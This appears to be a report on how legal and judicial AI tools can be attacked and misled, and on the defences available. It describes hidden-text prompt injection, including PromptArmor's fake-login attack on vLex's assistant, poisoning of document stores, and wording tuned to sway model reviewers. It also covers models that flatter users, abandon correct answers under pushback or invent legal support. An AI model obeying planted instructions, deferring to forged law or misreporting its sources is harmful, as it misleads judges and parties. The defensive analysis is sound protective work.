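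The researchers disturbed the rule by supplying the law on one of the wrong crimes. They disturbed the facts by adding the legal elements of a wrong crime, such as its required state of mind, to the end of the case description. They disturbed the conclusion by adding a sentence about somebody who thought the defendant had committed a wrong crime. The table shows how often each model still chose the right crime.

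| Model | No interference | Wrong law supplied | Wrong elements added | A pupil's opinion | A judge's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farui | 84.9% | 82.4% | 74.6% | 74.3% | 55.5% |
| Baichuan2 | 77.7% | 72.8% | 53.4% | 71.1% | 62.7% |
| ChatGLM3 | 73.4% | 65.2% | 64.4% | 64.2% | 52.0% |
| LLaMA3 | 67.9% | 47.1% | 43.0% | 42.3% | 37.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.1% | 62.5% | 59.6% | 54.7% | 47.8% |

Guessing would score 25%. The figures measure the models' accuracy, not how often they chose the crime the researchers had suggested, so they aren't attack success rates.

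The score of Farui, the only model built for legal work, fell by about 11 percentage points when it was given a pupil's opinion and by 29 when it was given a judge's. LLaMA3's score fell almost as much with the pupil's opinion as with the judge's. The paper seems to swap the sentences for judges and lawyers in its list of attacks, so the results labelled as a judge's may show the effect of a lawyer's opinion. The judge and lawyer results are within about five points of each other for every model except Farui.

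Supplying the right law helped all five models, raising LLaMA3's score from 67.9% to 83.4%. A court that gives its model statutes can expect better answers, but false or irrelevant statutes can also reach the model this way. For four of the five models, naming a wrong crime in the question hurt performance more than supplying the wrong law. Litigants don't write the court's question to the model, but they may influence it, because an appeal usually begins with the question its author wants the court to answer.

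The effect of the wrong elements is harder to interpret, because a careful person might also change their answer if a case description added that the defendant meant to start a fire. Smaller changes to the facts had smaller effects. Swapping everyday words for synonyms made almost no difference, but swapping legal terms for similar ones lowered each model's score by 4.6 to 6.6 points. Adding a sentence about a dark night suited to murder lowered LLaMA3's score by 3.6 points and the other models' scores by less than 2.5.

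An advocate can also leave a fact out. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* cites research in which LLMs silently assumed a value for missing information 41.1% of the time. If an employer's appeal omits the date the court notified the employer of the judgment, a model may assume the appeal arrived in time.

The models in J&H are now old, but the LexGuard tests showed related weaknesses in newer ones such as GPT-5.2. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) examines models that assess the work of other AI systems. Telling these models that the work had a certain fault influenced them far more than asking them to check for it. The effect was strongest when the claim was firm and credited to an expert. Naming a source without making a claim had about as much effect as meaningless filler.

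In four of its five sets of tasks, false claims of failure also overturned more correct verdicts than false claims of success did. If the same were true of a court's AI, a confident accusation would sway it more than a confident denial. But these weren't legal tasks, and the fifth set showed the reverse.

### Deference to authority and changing law

A model that can answer a question correctly may still give a wrong answer when shown a document that looks official. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sycophants in the Courtroom* with 1,127 multiple-choice questions on how one European Union law affects another, for example by correcting, extending or repealing it. The laws date from 1953 to 2025.

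The models answered first from memory, then with the real laws provided, and then with altered versions. An altered version might have a different date, a narrower scope or a changed relationship between two laws, but it never stated the wrong answer outright. The instructions let the models ignore text that seemed misleading. The researchers ran a similar test with medical questions.

| Model | Law, from memory | Law, genuine text | Law, altered text | Medicine, from memory | Medicine, altered text |
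|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 43.7% | 79.8% | 17.7% | 64.1% | 11.0% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% | 67.3% | 18.9% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% | 62.6% | 11.9% |
| Mistral-3 14B | 53.4% | 87.3% | 19.5% | 67.6% | 13.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9% | 88.4% | 13.7% | 80.7% | 51.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% | 84.1% | 54.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% | 86.9% | 18.8% |

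When given altered laws, six of the seven models did worse than guessing, which suggests that the false text led them to particular wrong answers. GPT-OSS 120B had answered 62.6% of the questions correctly from memory, so the altered laws turned many of its correct answers into wrong ones.

A lawyer given the same altered regulation might also get the question wrong, but could check it against the official text, which the models didn't have. The test is therefore stronger evidence that giving a model forged law is dangerous than that the model reasons badly.

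Molfetta and colleagues conclude that law is more vulnerable than medicine. That is true of the two GPT-OSS models, but four of the other five did worse on altered medical texts than on altered laws. They also argue that larger models defer more. Their evidence is thin, because the models come from different families, and within the GPT-OSS family a sixfold increase in size made almost no difference.

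Changes in the law are a particular problem because an outdated regulation still looks authoritative. Sometimes a new law replaces an old one without naming it, which lawyers call implied repeal. On questions about implied repeal, Gemini scored 98.8% with the genuine texts and Llama-3.1 scored 62.1%, so a good model can recognize implied repeal if it has the right documents. With altered documents, Gemini's score fell to 4.7%.

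An AI program wrote both the questions and the alterations, and other models judged the quality of the questions. A check by EU lawyers would make the exact figures more convincing.

#### Deference to the person asking

Lawyers can mislead their own research tools too. The Oklahoma Bar Journal (2026) warns that a tool may agree with a lawyer who wants support for a theory, even when contrary authority exists. *DLawBench* (2026) found that models in simulated consultations adopted a client's unverified version of events and sometimes invented legal support for it.

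Simple disagreement can have the same effect. *Resistant to Lawyers, Defeated by Disagreement* describes a test of 180 questions, mostly on American law, in which users pushed back without giving any legal reason. The models gave up a correct answer 62.1% of the time, according to *A Judge Found Hidden Instructions for AI in a Court Filing* (2026), an article by the Polish law firm Kancelaria Skarbiec. Most of these reversals came before users claimed professional credentials, whereas in J&H the supposed speaker's status mattered a great deal. This may be because users argued with the model in the first test, while J&H put an opinion in the case description.

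### Details that should not affect a sentence

Some details in a case file are true and belong there but should not affect the outcome. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested 65 kinds of these details on 16 models. They took 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments, changed one detail at a time to produce 177,100 versions, and asked the models to sentence the defendant. The details included the defendant's sex and ethnicity, the defence lawyer's sex, the level of the court and whether it broadcast the trial online. The researchers left out cases in which a detail was legally relevant, such as the defendant's occupation in a bribery case.

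They measured *inconsistency*, the share of cases in which changing a detail changed the sentence, separately from *bias*, a shift in one direction. Only a shift in one direction helps an attacker, as with blame for a crash. If mentioning an online broadcast changes the sentence in 20 of 100 cases and shortens it in 18 of those, a defendant has a good reason to mention it.

Hu, Xue and colleagues found both problems across the models. Bias was strongest for personal characteristics, which a defendant usually can't change but a lawyer can choose to mention or omit. A model's size and release date made no significant difference, so a court shouldn't assume that a newer model is fairer. Models that predicted the real sentences more accurately were also more biased, perhaps because they had learned human judges' biases along with their sentencing habits.

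A lawyer could use the experiment's method to search for details worth mentioning, by changing one detail and seeing what happens to the sentence. The experiment itself was not an attack on these models.

### Where advocacy ends

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Persuadability and LLMs as Legal Decision Tools*, point out that legal decisions require a response to the arguments of both sides. A model that no argument could persuade would be a poor legal assistant, so when a filing changes a model's answer, that doesn't prove anyone attacked the model.

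The table compares some ways to influence a model.

| What the lawyer does | Can the opponent see it? | Is it honest? | Would it matter to a careful person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens with a clear summary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cites a real case for something it didn't decide | Yes | No | Yes, until someone reads the case |
| Invents an expert's opinion | Yes | No | Yes, until someone checks |
| Uses true phrases chosen because a model overreacts to them | Sees the words, but perhaps not the purpose | Disputed | Hardly |
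| Hides an instruction | Only by inspecting the file | No | No |

A clear summary is ordinary advocacy, even if the lawyer writes it mainly for a model, because it also helps the judge and the opponent can answer it. The same is true of putting the best points first and last, although in J&H a planted opinion also had the most effect in those positions. Citing false authority is misconduct whether a person or a model reads it, so courts can punish it under existing rules.

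It is difficult to decide whether a lawyer should be allowed to choose a true phrase for its effect on a model. The lawyer can argue that the phrase is visible and accurate, and that advocates have always exploited their audience's weaknesses. Experiments have found that framing also influences human judges. If the court's tool gives too much weight to a true sentence, the court should fix the tool.

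The counterargument is that the phrase influences the decision without giving a reason for it. The opponent can answer an argument but may not notice that "a widely accepted approach" needs an answer. A lawyer can also test wording on a model far more thoroughly than on a person.

Suppose a model scores arguments out of 100, and 200 equally honest versions of a paragraph get an average score of 50. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4, the best version will typically score about 61. A lawyer who files that version gains about 11 points over the average without improving the argument, if the differences come from the wording and not from random variation in the model's answers.

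A lawyer may be able to test a brief on the same model the court uses. This differs from rehearsing arguments in front of a mock jury, which seems acceptable, because mock jurors don't decide the case. Repeated testing on the court's model is therefore a better warning sign than an unusual phrase in the brief. The test records would be evidence of what the lawyer intended, though a court might treat them as confidential preparation for the case.

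#### Contract wording aimed at AI review

The same problem arises in contracts, where there may be no judge to object. Suppose a supplier drafts a clause limiting its liability to a very small sum and adds that the clause reflects a balanced allocation of risk. The customer's lawyer skims the familiar phrase, but the customer's AI review tool treats the phrase as evidence that the clause is fair and doesn't flag it.

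In the Kancelaria Skarbiec article, Robert Nogacki calls this "contractual steganography", after the practice of hiding one message inside another. He argues that existing law could apply to it. Under American law, someone who tells a lie expecting it to be passed on can be liable to the person who relies on it. An AI tool that explains a contract is a little like an interpreter, so deliberately misleading the tool might count as misleading its user. American professional rules also treat some partly true statements as misrepresentations.

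The supplier can reasonably answer that the customer had the whole contract and chose to rely on a tool. A lawyer generally has no duty to point out relevant facts to the other side. "Balanced allocation of risk" may also be a fair description of the clause, since honest drafters use the phrase too. A rule against the phrase would ban a lot of ordinary contract language.

Nogacki acknowledges that nobody has tested the tactic on contracts in a controlled experiment. He relies on related studies, including one of 100 Indian Supreme Court decisions, in which legally irrelevant references to authority changed one model's verdict 37% of the time and another's 33%. In another study, adding an irrelevant reference to the weaker of two answers changed GPT-4's preference in 40% of cases when the answers were close in quality, but in only 4% to 9% when one was clearly better. If contracts work the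 same way, such wording might get a borderline clause past the reviewer, but not an outrageous one.

### The research tool as a target

An attacker may want access to a lawyer's research tool more than a favourable answer from it. With a stolen login, they could learn the other side's strategy or read confidential documents from clients with no connection to the case.

The flaw that the security company PromptArmor found in vLex's AI assistant, Vincent, in December 2025 could have exposed such a login. The practice-management company Clio had bought vLex for $1 billion the month before. PromptArmor's *Screen takeover attack in vLex (legal AI acquired for $1B)* describes a demonstration in which a user uploaded a document containing hidden text and asked an ordinary question about it. Vincent copied the hidden text into its answer, and the user's browser treated part of that answer as web-page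 code instead of text to display.

In the demonstration, the attack covered the screen with a fake vLex login page that sent whatever the user typed to the researchers. The researchers also got other code to run in the browser. Vincent saved its chats, so harmful code could run again each time someone opened that conversation. PromptArmor warned that an attacker could have taken over a user's session and reached client data.

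PromptArmor's *CaseBreak* doesn't report that anyone used the flaw outside the company's own tests. An earlier version called the problem "remote code execution", a term that often means control of a company's servers. The current version specifies that the researchers found no way to run code on vLex's servers or take data from other customers.

PromptArmor says that vLex acted quickly and made changes in line with its recommendations, but gives no technical details of the repair. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in such findings because it sells law firms reports on the security of AI products (Artificial Lawyer, *PromptArmor To Protect Lawyers From GenAI Vendor Security Risks*, 2025). Even so, vLex's changes suggest that it took the problem seriously.

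The model made a small mistake by repeating a passage from a document, which was roughly what the user had asked it to do. The danger came from the surrounding software, which ran the passage as code. A better model might not have helped. Mondaq recommends ranking AI tools by what they can execute instead of what they can read.

PromptArmor also advised firms not to upload documents from unverified sources on the internet. That advice is sensible for a case-law study found online, but litigators, like judges and forensic examiners, can't refuse the documents the other side supplies.

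### How a poisoned document store spreads

A false document in a research tool's database can affect many cases, as other kinds of data poisoning can. If a tool answers 100,000 questions a month and one answer in a thousand draws on a forged judgment, the forgery affects 100 answers a month until someone removes it.

The attack has to pass through several stages:

1. The false document enters the store.
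2. The search finds it relevant to somebody's question.
3. The model relies on it in the answer.
4. A lawyer or judge uses the answer without checking the source.

A law firm's internal collection is easier to reach than an official database of judgments, which would be hard to break into. The firm's collection may contain documents from opponents and websites. PromptArmor advised vLex customers to mark any collection that might contain untrusted documents and restrict who can see that collection. If it is open to the whole firm, a document uploaded for one client could influence advice to another.

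The attacker also needs the search to pick the forged document. A forged judgment on overtime pay won't affect a question about burglary, and even for a question about overtime, it may have to compete with hundreds of genuine judgments. A forgery on an obscure point has less competition but can mislead fewer people. The tests by Molfetta and colleagues began at the third stage, by giving altered laws directly to the models, so they show how much harm a false document could do once the tool has found it, not how often the tool would find it.

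If a document store keeps a separate list of which documents are current, an attacker could make an abolished rule appear to be in force by removing one entry, without forging a judgment. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested models that had to identify outdated documents with the help of such a list. When the list had gaps, the models missed problems they had caught from the documents alone. One model, Gemma, caught at most 5 of the 24 problems affected by a gap, however the researchers presented the list.

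A store shared by many cases can help investigators, because a court that discovers a forgery can find every affected case if the tool records which documents it used for each answer. Without those records, deleting the forgery still protects future cases, but the court can't tell which past cases to re-examine.

No deliberate poisoning of a major legal database appears to have come to light. But false authorities are already reaching courts by accident.

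### Invented citations

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) identified over 1,000 court filings with invented citations. A database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin had more than 1,247 cases by early 2026, according to Law and Other Things, an Indian legal blog. The two counts overlap because Liu and colleagues included his data. The blog reports that the pace rose from about two cases a week before spring 2025 to two or three a day by the end of that year. Some of the increase may be due to courts looking harder.

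Newer models still produce false citations. Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked over 8,000 citations. About 25% were false in the early GPT-3.5 models and 1.23% in the best version of GPT-4o, from 2024. But the rate rose to 6.57% in GPT-5.1, from late 2025. The researchers counted a citation as false only if the case didn't exist or its name and reference didn't match, so the true rates were probably higher.

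The more citations a filing has, the more likely it is to contain a false one. If each citation has an independent 6.57% chance of being false, a filing with 15 citations has a 64% chance of containing at least one false citation. At 1.23%, the chance is 17%. False citations may cluster in the same documents, in which case fewer filings would contain them. Newer models also cite more cases per document, and less famous ones, so readers have more to check and are less likely to recognise a fake.

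A false citation can also name a real case, so a lawyer who only checks that the case exists will miss the error. Liu and colleagues distinguish citations that give the wrong page, alter a quotation or misstate what the court decided. In September 2025, the Delhi High Court dealt with a citation to paragraphs that didn't exist in a real judgment.

Judges have already relied on invented cases. In March 2026, India's Supreme Court said that a trial court's use of judgments that AI had apparently made up might be misconduct and not merely a legal error, according to LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Flags Trial Court Citing “AI-Generated Fake Judgments”, Terms It Misconduct* (2026). On 2 July, in *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank*, it set aside orders of the national company law tribunal and its appeal tribunal because of non-existent judgments, Noor reports in *The Supreme Court Just Caught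 AI Faking Precedents*. The Alternative Law Forum quotes the court as ruling that a decision based on fake material "is no decision at all".

These look like accidents, but they would make a deliberate forgery easier to excuse. A lawyer who invents a helpful precedent can blame a chatbot if caught, and judges have heard that explanation from many people who were telling the truth. The lawyer may still be penalized, but probably only for carelessness.

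An invented case becomes harder to remove once a judge has cited it. The judge's decision is real, so a publisher may add it to a legal database and a research tool may later retrieve it. Another lawyer can then cite that decision for a rule that came from the invented case, and checking that the decision exists won't reveal the error.

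## Defences and their limits

Evidence of a hidden instruction or forged source is usually in the documents the software read, so a court that inspects only the finished text will often miss it.

The defences that Brazil's CNJ recommended to the country's courts on 9 June 2026 therefore start with those documents. The council approved its technical note unanimously, but the note doesn't bind any court. The CNJ distinguishes attacks that make the AI leak something, such as a password or sealed information, from attacks that change how the AI does its job. A program can search the output for a leak but not for a slant, so the council recommends several layers of defence.

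### The CNJ's layers

#### Before the model reads the filing

The CNJ wants courts to treat everything in a case file as untrusted data, including attachments, metadata and OCR text. The court's software would label each passage with its source document and page number, and mark it as material to analyse, never as an instruction to follow.

Such marking can work well against plain instructions. Breitinger and colleagues report that *spotlighting*, a method developed by Hines and colleagues, cut the attack success rate from over 50% to below 2%. But an attacker who learns a fixed set of markers can imitate them, so a court would do better to generate new ones for each filing. Marking also does little against a false claim, because the model can treat it as evidence and still accept it as true.

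The next layer separates visible text from suspicious text. To do this, the software has to keep details that ordinary extraction throws away, such as each passage's font size, colour, contrast, position and layer. It sends the model only what a person would normally see on the page and holds back tiny or white text, comments and unusual metadata. The CNJ would prefer a separate system to do this, so that the model never receives the raw file.

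This layer would stop the white text used in Connecticut, even if the model would otherwise have followed it. It would not stop an instruction in ordinary black type on page 180, and it can miss a tampered font because the text's size and colour look normal.

Software could catch the tampered font by running OCR on an image of the page and comparing the result with the extracted text. In a 10,000-word appeal, an OCR program that misreads 1% of words would produce about 100 mismatches. Most would be single words scattered through the document, but a hidden sentence would show up as a run of words found in only one version.

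This layer will also flag harmless files. A simple rule against invisible text would block all the text in many searchable scans, so the court would have to run its own OCR on the page.

The CNJ advises courts not to discard suspicious text silently. The software should store the passage and record where it appeared and why it was held back. The judge and the parties should then be notified through an entry in the case record. The judge decides on any penalty.

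CIJMG suggests filters that automatically remove hidden text and metadata. If nobody learns what a filter removed, a litigant can try again in every filing until something gets through, and a lawyer who unknowingly used a contaminated template never finds out. Keeping the removed text doesn't block an attack, but it makes repeated attempts riskier for the litigant.

For tools that search a document store, the CNJ recommends controls on where documents come from and whether they are current. These controls make it harder to plant a forged judgment, but they wouldn't catch a genuine judgment that relies on an invented case, because its source is a real court.

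#### What the model may return

The CNJ recommends that each tool produce its output in a fixed format. A summary would have separate fields for items such as the main facts, claims, legal grounds, disputed points and uncertainties. A classifier would give its label, its confidence, the reasons for the label and the alternatives.

A conventional program would then check the answer. A tool that only summarises does not need to write "I find for the claimant", so the program can block that phrase or send the answer to a person. This would stop many simulated rulings. It would help little with a tool that drafts judgments, because a draft judgment can legitimately contain the phrase.

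A fixed form can also make an omission easier to notice. If the summary has a field for the worker's reply and the model leaves it almost empty, a clerk may wonder why. But the model can instead fill the field with a weak version of the worker's argument. The CNJ accepts that output filters catch leaks and forbidden phrases much better than they catch subtle slanting.

The council also wants important statements to cite the page they came from. A reader who checks the citation can then catch a fact the AI invented. Checking won't expose a litigant's false claim, because the citation leads to the page where the litigant made it. It also won't expose an omission, because omitted material has no citation.

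A court could look for omissions by having software list the pages that the summary doesn't cite. If a summary of a 60-page reply cites only the first 20 pages, someone should check whether the other 40 contain only receipts or include the worker's best argument.

#### Logs and incident reports

The log that the CNJ recommends would link each answer to the passages it is based on. It would also record the model and its version, the court's instructions, any alerts and the person who asked. A court that suspects an attack should preserve the model's settings and a hash of the relevant passages as well.

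These records make it possible to rerun a case with and without the suspicious text. They don't prevent the first bad summary, and they are less useful if the supplier has withdrawn the model version that wrote it. Courts also can't easily keep them when judges use personal accounts.

Serious incidents should go to the court's cybersecurity team and, where appropriate, to a national centre. Rodrigo Badaró, the rapporteur, points out in the vote published in CNJ's *Nota Técnica* (2026) that a weakness in one court can spread further when courts share a platform. A prompt report from one labour court that uses Galileu could therefore protect the others that use it.

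#### Adversarial audits

In an *adversarial audit*, testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The CNJ recommends testing how the software processes documents as well as the model. A test of the model alone would miss a fault in the extractor. The test files would include hidden layers, faint text, misleading images and contaminated document stores.

The council also warns that very brief tests can create a false sense of security. If a court tests its AI with 50 attacks and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 6% (at 95% confidence), even if those attacks fairly represent the ones it will face. The court would need 300 failed attacks in a row to lower that limit to 1%, and the result still would not cover kinds of attack that the testers didn't try.

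Testing the layers together matters because they may all miss the same attacks. If each of three layers missed one hidden instruction in five, and their misses were independent, fewer than one in a hundred would pass all three. But a well-written false claim in visible type might pass every layer, because none of them checks whether claims are true.

The CNJ sorts its measures into three levels. The initial level includes logs, basic output controls and human supervision. The recommended level includes separating suspicious text, marking untrusted data and linking answers to evidence. Attacks by a test team and periodic adversarial audits appear only at the advanced level.

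The council recommends this sequence because it fears that courts told to do everything at once would comply only on paper. But a court could install the recommended measures without knowing whether they work. A short test with harmless planted instructions seems cheap enough to run from the start, even if a full audit has to wait.

Breitinger and colleagues propose something similar for forensic laboratories. Before the software processes any evidence, the examiner gives it a known test instruction to see whether planted text can steer it. Repeating the test after an update would show whether the update had made the system vulnerable. The researchers haven't yet evaluated the idea.

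### Simpler measures

Most judges can't rebuild their court's software, so simpler measures matter too. The table compares how five such measures handle three kinds of planted text. The entries are judgments based on how each measure works, not tested success rates.

| Measure | Instruction in white text | Instruction in ordinary type | False claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive prompt | May stop it | May stop it | Little effect |
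| Giving the model only visible text | Usually stops it | No effect | No effect if the claim is visible |
| Paper filing | Usually stops it | No effect | No effect if the claim is visible |
| A second model that looks for attacks | May find it | May find it | Little effect without other evidence |
| Letting the model see the images | No direct effect | May help if an image contradicts it | May help if an image contradicts it |

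#### Defensive prompts

A *defensive prompt* is text that a user adds to a request to warn the model about planted instructions. The version CIJMG proposed tells the model to obey only the person operating it and to report any attempt at manipulation before showing its draft. A judge can use it for free with any chatbot, including one the court doesn't control.

But a defensive prompt is only more text in the model's input, where it competes with the attacker's text. Breitinger and colleagues say that the effect of such warnings varies, and that software that automatically marks all outside material is a stronger defence. The Minas Gerais prompt also asks the model to report whether it obeyed the planted command, but that report is unreliable if the command has just misled the model.

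A more serious problem is that the prompt also tells the model to draft the punishment. If the model flags a suspected attack, it must write a section that imposes the maximum fine, reports the lawyer to the bar and notifies prosecutors. CIJMG elsewhere tells judges never to let AI weigh facts or decide the merits of a case. It also advises them to question the party before imposing such a fine, but the ready-made section omits this step.

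A false alarm would therefore come with a sanction already written. The model would also have to name the person who inserted the text, which it often can't know. A hidden instruction in an exhibit might come from whoever created the exhibit rather than the lawyer who filed it. Judges could avoid this danger by keeping the warning and deleting the part about punishment.

CIJAC's *Adesão à Nota Técnica CIJMG Nº 19/2026* (2026) adopts the Minas Gerais recommendations for the northern state of Acre and adds a longer defensive prompt by TRF5, one of Brazil's regional federal courts. The user pastes this prompt, which has 11 rules, in at the start of each session. If the model detects a serious sign of an attack, it should withhold the draft until the user confirms. It should also ask the user when the request and the attached material seem to conflict.

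These rules make a person decide at the right moment, but they all depend on the same model following them. An attack that gets past one rule may get past the rest. The prompt is also public, so an attacker can test filings against it. CIJAC justified its decision on the prompt's legal and governance merits and didn't cite any test of how often the prompt works.

#### Visible text, paper and images

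Some products try to give the model only the text that a person can see. In *When a filing says one thing to the judge*, a marketing piece, Thomson Reuters claims that its legal assistant CoCounsel puts imported Word and PDF files through OCR, so white or extremely small text never reaches the model. The method is sensible, but how well it works depends on how the OCR treats faint and tiny letters.

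Software that ignores hidden text also won't report it. Thomson Reuters says the software should flag such text and let a person decide. This requires more than OCR alone, such as the comparison of OCR with extracted text described above.

Paper filing works in much the same way, because printing removes a file's metadata, comments and hidden layers. A court can get most of that protection by converting each electronic page to an image and reading it with OCR. This would be far cheaper than returning to paper and would keep the original file for investigators.

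Giving a forensic model access to images addresses a different weakness. Breitinger and colleagues tried this with two models, and it defeated the rhinoceros trick for one of them. That is encouraging, but two models and one trick are a very small test. The method also needs a picture that settles the matter, which a chat log or a wage claim usually doesn't include.

Other measures in the same study limit what a misled agent can do. The examiner could give the agent a tool that writes files only inside the case folder, and mount disk images read-only.

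#### A second model as auditor

CIJMG also suggests using a second AI model to check the first. The second model can't detect what the summary left out if it sees only the summary, but the planted text may mislead it too if it also reads the filing. Breitinger and colleagues mention that AgentDojo, a test of attacks on AI agents, scores results with fixed checks instead of an LLM, because an LLM could be as vulnerable as the agent.

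A second model can still be useful. In contract tests by Heimann and colleagues, good general-purpose models found many planted instructions when asked to look for them. A court could use one to screen filings before the summariser reads them, and allow it to return only a warning and a page number. An attacker would then have to mislead both models, though the same text might mislead both if they are similar.

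### Is human review enough?

CIJMG claims that chambers staff can neutralise any injection that gets past the technical filters by reading and validating everything the AI writes. This is true of some attacks. An attentive clerk would stop a summary that ends with an order to grant the appeal, or one that describes an accident nobody mentioned.

The claim is much weaker for omissions. Suppose the model leaves out the worker's argument that the employer appealed too late. The clerk could read the whole summary and find nothing wrong, and she would discover the omission only by reading the worker's reply.

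Reading every filing in full as well as the summary would neutralise most attacks, but it would also use up most of the time that the tool saves. In 2025 the STJ received more than 15,000 cases per justice. A justice who worked 220 eight-hour days a year and did nothing else would have about seven minutes for each. Staff do much of the work, so this isn't the actual time spent on a case, but such a caseload makes it hard to promise careful review of every draft.

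#### Automation bias

Automation bias makes these omissions even harder to catch. It can lead someone to miss a problem because the software didn't mention it, or to accept bad advice despite evidence against it.

Breitinger and colleagues cite a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in which volunteers with a usually reliable computer aid did worse at monitoring a simulated flight task than volunteers without one. They missed events that the aid failed to report, and sometimes followed its advice even when other instruments correctly contradicted it. The volunteers weren't judges or pilots, and the aid was much simpler than an LLM, so the experiment shows that people can rely too much on a computer aid but doesn't measure how often this happens in courts.

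Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) found no sign that Dutch civil servants in an experiment followed an algorithm's advice more readily than the same advice from a human expert. The experiment took place soon after a scandal over an algorithm used by Dutch authorities, which may have made the participants more cautious. It also didn't test whether they would notice a deliberate omission from a summary.

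Breitinger and colleagues didn't test human examiners either, but their rule for counting an attack as successful accounts for automation bias. If the model gives a wrong answer, they count the attack as a success unless the model also gives a warning specific enough to lead the examiner to the error. Courts could use the same rule, because a line saying "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of a summary doesn't identify which page a judge should check.

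Where high caseloads turn review into the formality that the CNJ fears, a court can say that a person approved every decision, even though nobody had a realistic chance of noticing an attack. If reviewers open the original file in one case in ten, and spot a planted omission 80% of the time when they do, they catch only 8% of such attacks. At that rate, a fine of 10% would not deter someone who stands to gain the whole claim, unless the attack hardly ever changes the result.

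#### What reviewers need

According to Badaró's vote in the CNJ's decision, courts must do more to deal with the risk than state that a human makes the decision. Reviewers need the technical means to find, isolate and document an attack. In practice, they need access to the original file, links to the supporting pages, a clear display of any text the software held back, and a description of what the tool is supposed to produce. The CNJ also recommends training judges and staff before they use these tools, and regularly afterwards.

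Reviewers also need enough time to use these defences, and software can't give them that. A court could save some time by concentrating on cases where an omission would do the most harm, such as those involving prison or a missed deadline. It could also have a second person summarise the original file in a random sample of cases, without seeing the AI's summary. Large differences between the two summaries would deserve an explanation.

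A court can measure how often its reviewers catch omissions by planting known ones in some practice summaries. If staff find 12 of 50, human review misses about three in four. The test should use closed or invented cases, so that a planted mistake can't affect a real litigant.

Examiners of seized devices face the same problem with more material. Breitinger and colleagues recommend that examiners treat a model's output as a hypothesis and verify it before reporting it. If an allegation could decide a case, the examiner should be able to verify it from the original data without the model. Examiners can't check every message that the model left out as irrelevant, so they still need to search the rejected material.

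### Binding duties in Brazil

The technical note fills in details of a binding rule, CNJ's *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025). Article 10 bans court AI that doesn't allow human review of its results, or that makes users completely dependent on them. A judge's power to edit a draft is therefore a legal requirement as well as good practice. But allowing review doesn't guarantee that anyone reviews the results carefully.

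Article 11 requires regular audits and continuous monitoring of high-risk tools. CNJ's *Anexo da Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025) lists tools that help assess or weigh evidence in disputed cases as high-risk. A tool that rates how convincing a witness is would clearly be high-risk. A summariser is harder to classify, because it can change how a judge sees the evidence without openly weighing it.

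Each court classifies its own tools, but a national committee can change the classification. The committee can also order an assessment of a tool's effects on people's rights. If there are signs that a tool violates those rights, the bar and prosecutors can see these assessments and ask the committee to consider an audit. Outsiders can therefore challenge a court's view that its tool is safe.

Article 11 doesn't explicitly require audits to include simulated attacks. The preamble to the CNJ resolution says that audits should cover information security and robustness, which is a good argument for including such attacks. An auditor could still try to comply with the wording by reviewing documents and running tests on ordinary filings. The 2026 note describes adversarial tests much more clearly, but it isn't binding.

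### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets special requirements for high-risk systems. Annex III of the original text lists these as including systems that police use to evaluate the reliability of evidence, and systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a particular case. A tool that drafts a judgment would normally count as high-risk.

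The Act exempts some narrow procedural tasks, and its preamble gives the example of sorting incoming documents into categories. This exemption could cover some legal text classifiers that courts use for triage, even though a wrong label can delay an urgent case. A motor insurer's tool for dividing the blame for a crash also seems to fall outside Annex III, where the only insurance mentioned is life and health cover.

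Article 15 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against data poisoning and against inputs designed to make a model fail. The article doesn't use the term "prompt injection", but a planted instruction seems to be such an input. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system be able to stay aware of automation bias.

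Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires resilience to attacks but doesn't prescribe an adversarial audit. Developers have some choice about how to show that a court tool resists attacks, though it would be hard to do so without trying some. Article 55 expressly requires adversarial testing of the most powerful general-purpose models, but that duty falls on the company that makes the model. Its tests wouldn't reveal that a court's PDF extractor passes hidden white text to the model.

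#### When the duties apply

The AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a few days earlier the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone them. The technical standards that developers were supposed to follow weren't ready. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products.

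The amendment also weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that people using AI understood it well enough. They now have to take measures to support that understanding, a duty more easily met with a short course. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that organisations using high-risk systems must still ensure that the people overseeing them are competent.

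Older systems may get much longer to comply. While the amendment was still under negotiation, Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, reported that systems already on the market before the new deadline would have to comply only if someone significantly changed them. For systems intended for public authorities, which would normally include courts and police, the exemption would end in 2030. If a supplier sold a police force an evidence tool in November 2027 and no one significantly changed it, suspects could therefore have about three years to study the tool before the robustness duty applied to it.
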